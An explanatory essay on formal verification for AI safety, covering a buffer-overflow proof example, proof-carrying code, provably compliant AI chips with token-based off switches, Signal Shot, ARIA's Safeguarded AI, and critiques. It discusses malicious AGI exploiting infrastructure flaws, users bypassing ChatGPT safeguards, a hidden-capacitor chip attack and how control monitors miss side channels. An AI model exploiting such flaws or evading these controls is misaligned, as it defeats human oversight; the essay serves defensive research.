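# Whether formally verified hardware, software and networks are feasible for AI safety

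## What a proof about a computer system shows

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets its designers' requirements. The designers write the requirements in a precise language, describe the system in mathematics, and prove that the description meets the requirements in every case it allows. The idea is about as old as programming, but for most of its history people had to write the proofs by hand, and software teams used the method for only a few exceptional programs. It matters to AI safety because a capable AI, or an attacker using one, may find flaws that human testers miss. Some researchers want to run powerful AI systems only on computers and networks whose security has been formally verified.

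A *specification* states precisely what a system must do or must never do. The *implementation* is what runs, such as machine code in memory, a chip or a switch in a rack. A *model* is a mathematical description of the implementation, and a *proof* is a chain of logical steps showing that the model meets the specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) adds a model of the environment, which is everything outside the system that can act on it. For a secure computer, the environment includes the attacker. A proof therefore relates mathematical descriptions to one another and does not directly cover the implementation.

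### A worked example

Consider a program that copies data into a buffer, a strip of memory 64 bytes long whose bytes carry the numbers 0 to 63. A caller supplies `off`, the position at which the copy starts, and `len`, the number of bytes to copy. Writing past the end of a buffer is an old and common way for an attacker to take over a machine, so the program copies only if

off + len ≤ 64.

The specification is that the program never writes outside the buffer. The program copies one byte at a time and keeps a counter *i*, which starts at 0 and goes up by 1 after each byte. Each write goes to byte `off` + *i*, and the program writes only while *i* is smaller than `len`. So `off` + *i* < `off` + `len` ≤ 64, which puts every write at byte 63 or lower. Neither `off` nor *i* is ever negative, so no write falls below byte 0. This proof covers all of the infinitely many pairs of numbers at once.

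The model in this proof is arithmetic over ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit. Many programs store such values in 32 bits, and an unsigned 32-bit integer runs only from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Past the top it starts again from zero, like the odometer of a car. Suppose a caller sends off = 4,294,967,288 and len = 16. The true sum is 4,294,967,304, which is $2^{32} + 8$, and the machine keeps only the 8. Since 8 is less than 64, the check passes. The copy then starts more than four billion bytes beyond the beginning of the buffer. (On a machine with 32-bit addresses the address wraps round as well, and the first eight bytes land just in front of the buffer.)

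Nearly all the pairs that the check accepts are unsafe. For each of the $2^{32}$ values of `off`, exactly 65 values of `len` give a machine sum between 0 and 64, so about 279 billion pairs pass, of which only 2,145 are safe. Yet a tester who drew pairs at random would need about 66 million draws, on average, to hit an unsafe pair that passes. A tester who tried only small values would never hit one, but an attacker who knows about wrap-around could choose one on the first attempt.

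The repaired program copies only if

len ≤ 64 and off ≤ 64 − len.

If `len` is at most 64, then 64 − len is not negative, so the machine's subtraction agrees with ordinary subtraction. The second condition then gives off + len ≤ 64 in ordinary whole numbers, and the original proof is valid. The second condition is not enough alone, because when `len` is 65 the machine computes 64 − 65 as 4,294,967,295, and every value of `off` satisfies it.

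Programmers have made this mistake even with programs that had been proved correct. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct in a well-known textbook. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to be searched. Bentley's program found the middle of the range by adding the two end positions and dividing by two, and for lists of about a billion items or more the sum overflowed. The flaw went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had put the same flaw into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. His first fix for the C language relied on the result of adding two signed numbers past their limit, which, as a reader pointed out, the C standard leaves undefined.

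Every step in the buffer proof is correct, and the conclusion is true of whole numbers. It carries over to a machine only if the model includes everything the machine can do.

### Why a proof covers cases that tests miss

With 32-bit integers the number of cases is finite, so in principle a tester could try them all. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why this rarely helps. A machine with *n* bits of memory has up to $2^n$ states, and the 64-byte buffer alone can hold $2^{512}$ different contents, a number with 155 digits. Testers can check only a tiny fraction of these states. They can show that a bug exists by finding one, but if they find none, there could still be bugs in the states they didn't check.

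A proof avoids the count with an *invariant*, a property that is true in every starting state, stays true after every step of the program, and rules out a violation. In the buffer program, the invariant is that the counter never exceeds `len` and that the check held when the copying began. An engineer can prove each part by examining the code for a single step, and induction extends the result to runs of any length.

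Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do a given thing. Kang and Kim stress that it may still be possible to prove a particular program secure, though people sometimes take Turing's result to mean otherwise. However, some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given theory, and there is no general rule for when to stop looking for one. Kang and Kim also prove that better guessing does not turn testing into proof, because any automated search that gives up after a set budget will report "no violation found" on infinitely many unsafe programs, however clever the AI behind it. They conclude that engineers should design a system so that its proof exists before deployment, instead of building it first and hoping to prove it afterwards.

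### How people obtain proofs

Automatic solvers require the least work from their users. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and searches for values that make it true; an SMT solver also handles arithmetic and other kinds of data. For the buffer program, an engineer would ask for values of `off` and `len` that pass the check but still cause a write outside the buffer. The solver either returns such a pair or reports that none exists. Hackage's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch* shows a solver-based tool finding the overflow in Bloch's midpoint calculation without human help. The engineer still has to choose the model, and the tool would have found no overflow if the example had declared its inputs as whole numbers of unlimited size. Solvers also work only on restricted classes of questions, and large formulas can take impractically long to solve.

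Model checking explores every state a model can reach and looks for violations of a property. People supply the model and the property, and the tool usually returns a failing run when it finds a violation. Each extra bit of memory can double the number of states, so engineers apply the method to protocols, blocks of a chip, or simplified models of larger systems. Seshia and colleagues report that chip designers routinely use both model checking and theorem proving.

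Proof assistants such as Rocq, Lean and Isabelle can handle systems with huge or infinite numbers of states, because the user supplies a general argument and the program checks each step. Writing these arguments has been laborious. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. It also reports that an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line proof about another compiler in roughly four days, with a human expert stepping in when it got stuck. AI agents can take over writing the argument, but someone still has to decide what to prove. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reduces human review of such work to asking whether the proof passed the checker and whether the statement it proves is the intended one.

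### The layers of a computer system

The buffer program depends on an operating system, a processor design, the physical chip and often a network. A flaw in any of these can make the program behave in ways that its proof ruled out.

| Layer | What it is | What a proof about it usually takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The program that does the user's work | The compiler and the operating system behave as described |
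| Operating system | Software that shares the machine among programs and keeps them apart | The processor and devices behave as described |
| Firmware | Built-in software that starts the machine and drives its parts | The same, and the device runs the code that people examined |
| Instruction set architecture (ISA) | The contract for what each machine instruction does | The chip honours the contract |
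| Register-transfer level (RTL) | The chip's design as registers and the logic between them | The design tools translate it faithfully into a circuit |
| Silicon | The physical chip | The factory built the design, and the circuit acts as ideal logic |
| Network | Devices that forward packets by rules (the data plane), and the protocols and configurations that compute those rules (the control plane) | Each device follows its rules |

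A *refinement* proof connects one layer to the next by showing that a detailed system behaves only in ways that a simpler description allows. For example, the buffer program over whole numbers is a simple description of the 32-bit program. Unlike the original 32-bit version, the repaired one refines this description, because it never makes a copy that the whole-number program would reject. Refinements can be chained. If the machine code refines the source program, and the source program refines the specification, then the machine code refines the specification.

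CompCert supplies one such link. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) states that if the compiler succeeds and the C program never does anything the language leaves undefined, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. This guarantee doesn't cover a program that divides an integer by zero, for example. It also doesn't show that the source program is correct, which is why *Metamath Zero* (2019) calls a verified compiler only half the story.

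Another way is to leave the compiler out and prove things about its output. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) describes how researchers did this for seL4, a small operating-system core, by showing that its binary refines its C code. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) started from the exact bytes the compiler produced for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used in teaching. The compiler had replaced one division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication by a huge constant, and the proof had to show that this gives the right answer. It does so only because 64-bit multiplication wraps round, which is the same feature of machine arithmetic that breaks the buffer check.

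In a single-author account of a small chip project, Hickey reports using Lean to check the step from the specification to pieces of circuit design that his tools emitted. For the lower-level steps, from those pieces to the final network of logic gates, he relied on SAT solvers because no general tool existed to bring Verilog, the language of his RTL, into Lean. In the design he submitted on August 10, 2026, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) came from Lean-checked sources, and AI agents had written the RTL for the rest.

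### What people still have to trust

The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold of the real system. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich list the Rocq proof checker and their model of a RISC-V computer, which combines the official description of the RISC-V instruction set with their own description of memory, devices and power failures. The official description wrongly allowed one processor core to revive a memory mapping that another core had just deleted. They found this error only because they could not complete a proof.

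People trust proof checkers because they are small. Lean's developers call its core checker the kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel), and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as a flaw that lets the kernel accept a false statement. One accepted falsehood is enough to prove anything. The August release notes from Lean (2026) describe a 32-bit counter in the software beneath the kernel that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. An attacker could have used the resulting memory corruption to prove a falsehood. This is the same mistake as in the buffer program. A separately written checker called nanoda did not share the flaw. Running a proof through several checkers is a sensible defence, but the same notes report a different bug where both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the invalid proof.

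According to Kang and Kim, a proof about a computer system depends on four conditions. The checker must accept only real proofs, the logical theory behind the proof must be consistent, the specification must mean what people think it means, and the model must match the deployed system. For a claim that something never happens, the theory only has to be consistent. If it proved such a claim and the claim were false, some finite run would show the violation. The theory could also prove that the violation occurs, and so would contradict itself. Mathematicians also depend on sound checkers, consistent theories and appropriate definitions, but only engineers need the model to match a deployed machine, and an adversary can test that match.

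### Kinds of property

A *safety* property forbids some bad event, such as a write outside the buffer. Any violation happens at an identifiable moment, so a finite record of a run can show it. This sense of "safety" is narrower than the one in "AI safety". A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that a computer halts after an operator orders it to stop. No finite record can refute such a property, because the good event might still happen later. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because "halts within ten seconds" fails at a definite moment. Only a model that includes a clock can express such a deadline.

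A safety property alone permits a system that does nothing. The main xv6 theorem covers a user who types `echo hello world`, and it restricts the reply to `hello world` or one of a list of errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge that a machine that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, but point out that anyone can run the system and see the words appear.

*Non-interference* means that one party's secrets cannot affect what another party observes. Proving it requires comparing runs that differ only in the secret and showing that the observer sees the same thing in each. Refinement does not automatically preserve non-interference. For example, if a specification allows a device to answer either 0 or 1, a device that always answers with a secret bit refines the specification but reveals the secret. The xv6 proof does not establish non-interference, so it leaves open whether one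 program can learn another's data. Even a system with a proof of non-interference may leak secrets through side channels such as timing or power use if its model omits them.

These distinctions matter when setting requirements for a secure AI data centre. The requirement that an AI agent never open a connection outside an approved list is a safety property, while the requirement that one customer's data stay hidden from another is non-interference. Secrecy of a model's weights is harder to state. The model's answers to users depend on the weights, so strict non-interference would forbid the service altogether, and the specification has to say how much information about the weights the answers may leak.

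Whether such proofs would be useful against a capable AI, or an attacker using one, therefore depends on how much of the real machine and network the formal models can cover, which properties people manage to state and prove, and how much work the proofs take for systems as large as those that run AI.

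## The case that AI safety needs provably secure infrastructure

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, make the most ambitious argument for formal verification in AI safety in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that people can stay in control of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) only if the computers it runs on and the machines it could misuse provably obey human rules. Both also contributed to the framework proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). In that framework, a safe system comes with a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that supplies a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

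### Why a capable attacker calls for proof

Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Attackers may always be better than testers at finding flaws. Tegmark and Omohundro apply the same reasoning to infrastructure, where people keep finding serious flaws even in basic components such as the bash shell, which runs commands on Unix-like machines.

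They also make the stronger claim that wherever no proof of safety exists, there must be a way to violate safety. They base it on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that every statement that follows from a set of axioms can be proved from them, and on the fact that a computer has finitely many states. The claim is correct for a fully described finite machine. If no run of the machine reaches a forbidden state, a list of all the reachable states, each one checked, is a proof of safety. (The safe but unprovable programs that Kang and Kim discuss need unlimited memory.) But the list may be too long to write down, so engineers who have failed to find a proof can't conclude that their system has a flaw.

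Even if a flaw exists, an attacker still has to find it. Tegmark and Omohundro forecast that malicious AGIs would very likely find and exploit such flaws. The buffer program makes this plausible, because an informed attacker could immediately trigger a flaw that random tests would usually miss. Cryptography is an exception. Every encrypted system has a way in, because an attacker could guess the key, but guessing a 256-bit key would take about $2^{255}$ attempts on average. Cryptographers typically prove that anyone who broke a scheme in a realistic time could also solve a mathematical problem that they believe is hard, though nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware proofs in the same style, and their devices rely on keys and signatures, so their guarantees would depend on the same unproved assumption.

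Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even if a system were safe without a proof, people would still have to decide whether to rely on it. They add that a capable adversary could fake evidence of safety but not a valid proof of something false.

### What a proof rules out

If a proof shows that an attack is impossible, no attacker can carry it out, however intelligent. This conclusion follows deductively, but it is about a model of the machine. It applies to a real machine only if the model matches the machine and Kang and Kim's other conditions hold.

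Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model may be wrong and suggest putting a number on the error. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The real system then meets its specification with probability at least

$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$.

Over a million steps, the guarantee is at least 99.9% if ε is one in a billion, but only about 37% if ε is one in a million. A modern processor core runs a million clock cycles in less than a millisecond, so a hardware model would need an extremely small ε for the guarantee to be useful. An attacker will also look for the steps at which the model is wrong, so the bound on ε has to hold for steps the attacker chooses, which is much harder to establish than an average error rate.

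Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI is most dangerous when it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would itself require accurate models. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the defender's model has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker has to predict only the one it uses. The second, better reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and with a formal model these are at least written down where regulators and outside experts can challenge them.

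### Why an untrusted AI could write the proofs

Proofs for large systems have usually been too expensive to produce, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to change this. They treat writing a proof as a search through candidate proofs. The number of candidates grows exponentially with proof length, but each one is quick to check. For example, Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a proof checker of about 300 lines of Python whose running time grows linearly with proof length.

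Breaking a proof into parts makes it much easier to find. If a proof is a string of 2*n* bits, there are $2^{2n}$ candidates. Searching for two *n*-bit halves separately takes at most $2^n + 2^n$ tries. For *n* = 40, that reduces about $10^{24}$ candidates to about two trillion. This requires an intermediate statement where the two halves meet. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at proposing one, since programmers usually have an informal argument for why each part of their code works.

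The AI that writes the proof can be unreliable or even hostile, because a bad proof will fail the check. In their scheme, AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker, and people keep control of the specification. Since checkers have had bugs, Lean's developers now run a public arena where anyone can submit an independently written checker, so that disagreements between checkers expose errors. No comparable check exists for the specification, and a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

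Turing's result does not rule out this plan, because nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. The machine runs only programs that come with a proof of safety. This excludes some safe programs, which makes the machine less useful but no less secure. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend creating the code and the proof together, so that the AI produces only programs it can prove safe.

### Proof-carrying code

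George Necula described this arrangement in a 1998 thesis and called it *proof-carrying code*. It lets a receiver run a program without trusting its sender. The receiver publishes a policy, and the sender supplies the program with a proof. The receiver then uses the program itself to derive a formula which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The receiver runs the program only after checking that the proof establishes this formula.

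Suppose the policy forbids writes outside the 64-byte buffer. The receiver's formula for the repaired program is that every write lands between byte 0 and byte 63 whenever the 32-bit values of `off` and `len` pass both conditions. This is true, so the sender can prove it. The corresponding formula for the original program is false, so a sound checker will reject any proof the sender attaches. If somebody alters the program in transit, the receiver derives a new formula, which the old proof usually doesn't prove. If it does, the altered program also satisfies the policy.

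Early uses covered modest policies such as type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the scheme to any requirement that people can state formally. In their version, AI discovers the algorithm and writes the program and its proof, and powerful computers run only such programs. Checking the proofs needn't slow the machine down much, because the operating system can record which ones it has already checked.

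Tegmark and Omohundro also want deployed AGI itself to consist of proof-carrying code. They consider neural networks too messy for this, so other AI tools would first have to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software. This is the most speculative part of the plan. They admit that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, in which case the method could arrive too late. The proposals for securing machines and networks do not depend on this method.

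### Provably compliant hardware

A program's proof is of little use if an attacker can run the program on a machine that doesn't check proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose *provably compliant hardware*, devices proved to operate only under specified conditions. Each device enforces a *provable contract*, a formal rule that secure hardware checks before allowing an action. The rule might require a valid signature or a program that carries a proof. A *provable meta-contract* governs changes to such rules, for instance by specifying a voting procedure.

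They give several examples for AI chips:

- A chip with a trusted clock could refuse to run a program after its expiry date. They call this "mortal AI".
- A chip with a location sensor could refuse to work outside permitted areas.
- A chip could require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would pass them on to its machines.
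- A device that senses tampering could erase its cryptographic keys.

The tokens also provide an off switch. If the issuer released one token per chip every hour, valid for that hour only, it could stop all the chips within an hour by releasing no more. Engineers can state this safety property precisely because it has a deadline. A proof would have to cover the signature check, the clock and every way the chip might compute without a token.

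The other examples depend more on physics. A geofence is only as reliable as the sensor that reports the location, and Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors as an open research problem. For tamper detection, they suggest measuring temperature, electromagnetic fields, acceleration and pressure. Their goal is a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack, but nobody has such a proof. They also note that an attacker could deliberately trigger the erasure to disable machines.

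### What the proposal needs at each layer

Dalrymple and colleagues want the proofs to cover the physical level because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Simple components such as sensors, memory and processors would each have a proof, and engineers would combine these into proofs about larger systems. Tegmark and Omohundro leave parts of the stack unspecified, so some of the requirements below are only implied by their proposal.

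| Layer | What the proposal needs |
|---|---|
| Application | Every program on a powerful machine carries a proof that it meets a specification suited to its risk |
| Operating system | The system is itself proof-carrying code and runs only programs whose proofs pass |
| Firmware | Nothing can run before the proof checker, and nobody can replace the checker without permission |
| Processor and accelerator design | The circuit design provably follows its instruction set and gives no way round the checks |
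| Silicon and packaging | Physical models cover memory, clocks, sensors and tampering, and the device does not leak its keys |
| Factory and supply chain | The factory builds the proved design, and inspectors can detect hidden changes |
| Network | Protocols provably protect tokens and messages, and the whole stays secure when attackers take over some devices |

The factory belongs in the table because a chip can be compromised during manufacturing even if its design is perfect. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which a manufacturer hides a tiny capacitor in the circuit. Repeatedly running a rarely used instruction charges the capacitor until it gives the attacker access. No proof about the RTL would reveal this, because the capacitor is not part of it.

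The network is the least developed part of the case. Tegmark and Omohundro mostly use "network" to mean a group of devices that enforce contracts and monitor one another for intrusion. They say little about the routers and switches that carry messages or the protocols that configure them. Dalrymple and colleagues come closer to addressing this infrastructure in a short example about data centres. The specification in that example covers resistance to break-ins and legal limits on computing power, and the world model includes the isolation of customers from one another.

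Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the GPUs that run AI and the factories that make them. They would have verified devices block every stage of a terrorist attack with an engineered virus, from the AI that designs the virus to the DNA synthesiser (a case that critics dispute) and the drones that spread it. They compare the policy to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce it automatically. Every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to take part.

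### From controlling AI to protecting infrastructure

Omohundro's aim is infrastructure that is safe against attacks by AI, as he told a reader who asked online whether he meant to prove that a brain-like system would always act safely. He wants software without security holes, cryptography that withstands mathematical attack, hardware that leaks no signals to an adversary's sensors, and social institutions that resist manipulation. Designers would prove that adversaries in a specified class cannot violate specified safety criteria. Provable protection for AI hardware would allow firm limits on how much computing power an AI can use and whether it can copy itself.

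This aim is more defensible than the one in the 2023 paper because it needs no formal definition of harm to humans and no proof about a neural network. The phrase "in a specified class" also makes clear that the guarantee depends on what the designers assume an attacker can do. Omohundro adds that punishment will not deter people or AIs that can release harmful agents anonymously, so the infrastructure itself has to withstand attack.

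Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept part of the programme. They argue that safety-critical AI needs quantitative guarantees, but they recommend funding cheaper methods, such as testing, alongside formal ones. They think verified cybersecurity, geofencing and remote off switches may be feasible even if the most ambitious proposals are not.

### Signal Shot

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that no AI could yet verify code automatically at the level they needed, but they were hopeful that one soon would. Tegmark (2025) reported rapid progress in *Provably Safe AI*. AI's success rate at verifying existing code rose from 68% to 96% in a year. In a harder task, AI had to write both the code and the proof from a specification supplied by people. It succeeded in 82% of cases with Dafny, a language built for verification, but in only 44% with Rust and 27% with Lean. These results support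 the forecast that AI would learn to write proofs, but they do not show how well it can handle a large system whose parts depend on one another.

In April 2026, the messaging service Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the non-profit organisation that develops Lean announced a project called Signal Shot. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, it aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation, which protect the messages of more than 100 million people. Earlier proofs covered much less. Those described in Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* covered only the core of one new component, though they run whenever Signal's engineers change the code and warn them if, for instance, the change could make the program crash.

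*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) describes the stages of a verification project. One group proves security properties of the abstract protocols against a mathematical model of an attacker, while another proves that individual Rust functions compute the right results. The project then has to connect the two sets of proofs so that the security proofs apply to the actual code, and later cover whole messaging sessions and combinations of protocols.

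One of the functions, from a library for elliptic-curve cryptography, reduces a very large number modulo the prime $p = 2^{255} - 19$. The number is stored in five 64-bit pieces. Programmers optimised the code for speed, and it is hard to confirm by reading that its answer is right. The specification requires that the output equal the input modulo *p* and that each of the five pieces stay below a stated limit. Such limits let later arithmetic avoid the kind of overflow that broke the buffer program.

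People write these specifications, coding agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them. A tool called Aeneas first translates the Rust code into Lean, so if Aeneas makes a mistake, the proof could apply to a different program. The project's software lists every axiom and every `sorry`, Lean's marker for an unproved step, so readers can see what they are still trusting.

Tegmark has called Signal "the first ever formally verified messaging app", but the published stages of the verification project cover only the protocols and the Rust library beneath the app. They leave out the phone's operating system and chip, and an attacker who controls either can read messages before Signal encrypts them. The project is a good test of whether AI can help verify widely used software, but it provides no evidence about provably compliant hardware.

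### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a larger, £59 million programme. Dalrymple launched it to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he later stopped a competition for teams to develop specialised AI because he had come to expect general-purpose models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

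Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. Her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million meant for that training work into open-source tools that many AI agents can use to build models and proofs. She has made cybersecurity the first application, and possible targets include processor designs, processor firmware, and the protocols by which processor cores share memory. She expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and the programme funds ways for them to examine these. She considers it an open question how much AI can help, because that still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

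The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme describes a funding call that closed on 1 July 2026. It invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to evaluate them as adversaries would. The adversarial evaluation matters to the argument because a proof cannot test its own assumptions about the machine or the attacker.

The political forecast has fared worse than the technical one. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and ARIA says events have disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The essay *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* argues that a serious AI-powered attack would create sudden demand for secure infrastructure, and that people should have detailed plans ready. Even then, an electricity company could install a verified firewall without waiting for anyone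 else, but limits built into AI chips wouldn't restrain an AI whose operators could get enough chips without them.

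## The case that proofs cannot secure real infrastructure

Most critics of provably safe systems accept that formal verification works for software but doubt that it can give guarantees about machines in the physical world. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann (2025) says the two most substantive critiques she knows are Andrew Dickson's August 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and Hatfield-Dodds's October 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, says that he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of safety methods, but that many papers claim too much for it.

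### Four levels and the gaps between them

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: property, specification, implementation and reality. A *property* is something people want to be always or never true, and the specification should ensure it. He sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between neighbouring levels.

All three gaps appear in the buffer program. The first is between what people want, which is to stop callers from attacking the machine, and the specification, which only forbids writes outside the buffer. A program could meet that specification and still let a caller read a password stored past the end of the buffer. The second gap, between specification and implementation, arose because 32-bit arithmetic differs from whole-number arithmetic, and a proof can close it. The last gap is physical, since a fault in the chip could change the counter after the check has passed. No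 proof about the program can rule this out, so the evidence has to come from measurement and inspection.

Dickson gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified with a tool called PropCheck. This guaranteed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but it did not guarantee a successful descent or rule out a short circuit or defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

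These numbers are for accidents and do not apply to security. An attacker on a network usually cannot touch the hardware and has to get in through the software, so removing software flaws could prevent a much larger share of attacks than of crash landings.

Dickson's argument about identity is harder to answer. Someone who buys a chip with a valid proof cannot easily tell whether the proof describes that particular chip, and someone who uses an AI service over the internet never sees the machine. Dickson concludes that guarantees about deployed systems would require intensive, continuous physical inspection. He doubts AI companies would agree to this and thinks giving inspectors so much access would create new security risks. Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, but she accepts that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered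 with the hardware. A signature shows only that something holding the right key produced it. It would not reveal an extra circuit added by the factory, so some inspection would still be necessary.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that Dalrymple and colleagues have only moved the problem, because they now have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather they did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and arguing why it would or wouldn't. But a specification together with a model of the attacker is already a precise threat model, and a proof covers every combination of moves that the attacker model allows. Both methods will miss any kind of attack that the threat model leaves out.

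### Models that are sound but not exact

Ammann's main reply is that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. Let *R* be everything the real system can do, *M* everything the model allows, and *S* everything the specification allows. If

$R \subseteq M$ and $M \subseteq S$,

then $R \subseteq S$, and the real system meets the specification. The model may allow many things that never happen, and verification researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*. In Ammann's example, a model claims only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting state of the system, which Dickson had said would be unobtainable for most AI threats. The proof about the repaired buffer program already uses this method. It allows callers to send any two 32-bit numbers, so nobody has to predict what they will send.

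However, a model that allows too much cannot be used to prove anything useful. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 1 and a program computes *x* − *x*, which is always 0. Simple interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity, treats the two copies of *x* as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1. This range contains the true answer, but it is too wide to prove that the result stays below 0.5. Better methods track how the two copies are related, but they need more computation. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible for the systems that matter.

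A proof can establish that $M \subseteq S$, but $R \subseteq M$ is a claim about the world. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to model the soft rubber of the bat. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but she notes that it has no certified error bound. She would add a monitor that compares the running system with its model and switches to a safer mode when they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says that it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. But a monitor would still be useful then, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. A more serious problem is that a monitor cannot detect some violations. For example, a chip may leak a key through its power use while all its ordinary outputs remain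 correct.

The two sides also disagree about how strong a guarantee has to be. Dickson says that advocates expect failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe answers that the framework also accepts a proved bound on the probability of harm. Dickson responds that only bounds very close to certainty would be interesting when an adversary is looking for the exceptions. This argument is persuasive for computers, since attackers can usually try again. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

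### Whether known physics supplies the model

Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things. Omohundro disagrees, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. These theories hold up to energies of about $10^{11}$ electron volts, while chemical bonds involve fewer than 10. An attacker would therefore find it very hard to push a computer into conditions that the known laws don't cover.

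One commenter replied that nobody can calculate what these laws imply for most everyday objects. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, often taken from experiments rather than derived from deeper theory. The commenter doubted that someone who knew only quantum field theory could predict how water freezes under pressure. A second commenter argued that physicists know what each approximation leaves out, and that a computer with unlimited power would get the freezing point right. But today's supercomputers can apply the theory of quarks directly to only about two protons or neutrons, and an oxygen nucleus has 16. The second commenter still thought the critics were probably right about formal verification.

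Omohundro points out that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. A weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* obeys

$m\,\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -kx$,

where *x* is its distance from rest and *v* its speed. The energy $E = \frac{1}{2}mv^2 + \frac{1}{2}kx^2$ changes at the rate $v(m\,\frac{dv}{dt} + kx)$, which the equation makes zero. Since *E* never changes, the weight never moves further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from rest, however long anyone waits. This is a guarantee about all future time from one line of algebra. But it holds only if nobody touches the weight. Someone who pushes it gently in time with its swing can drive it past any limit, and the equation has no term for the push. An attacker who heats a chip or disturbs its power supply is likewise outside a model that describes only the undisturbed circuit.

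Engineering design rules have the same difficulty. Omohundro noted that bridges stand for centuries because engineers follow such rules, and he proposed having AI prove in Lean that a design follows them. The first commenter answered that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but that a designer who wanted it to collapse could probably make it do so while obeying every rule. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said that formal models would have to cover each class of attacker.

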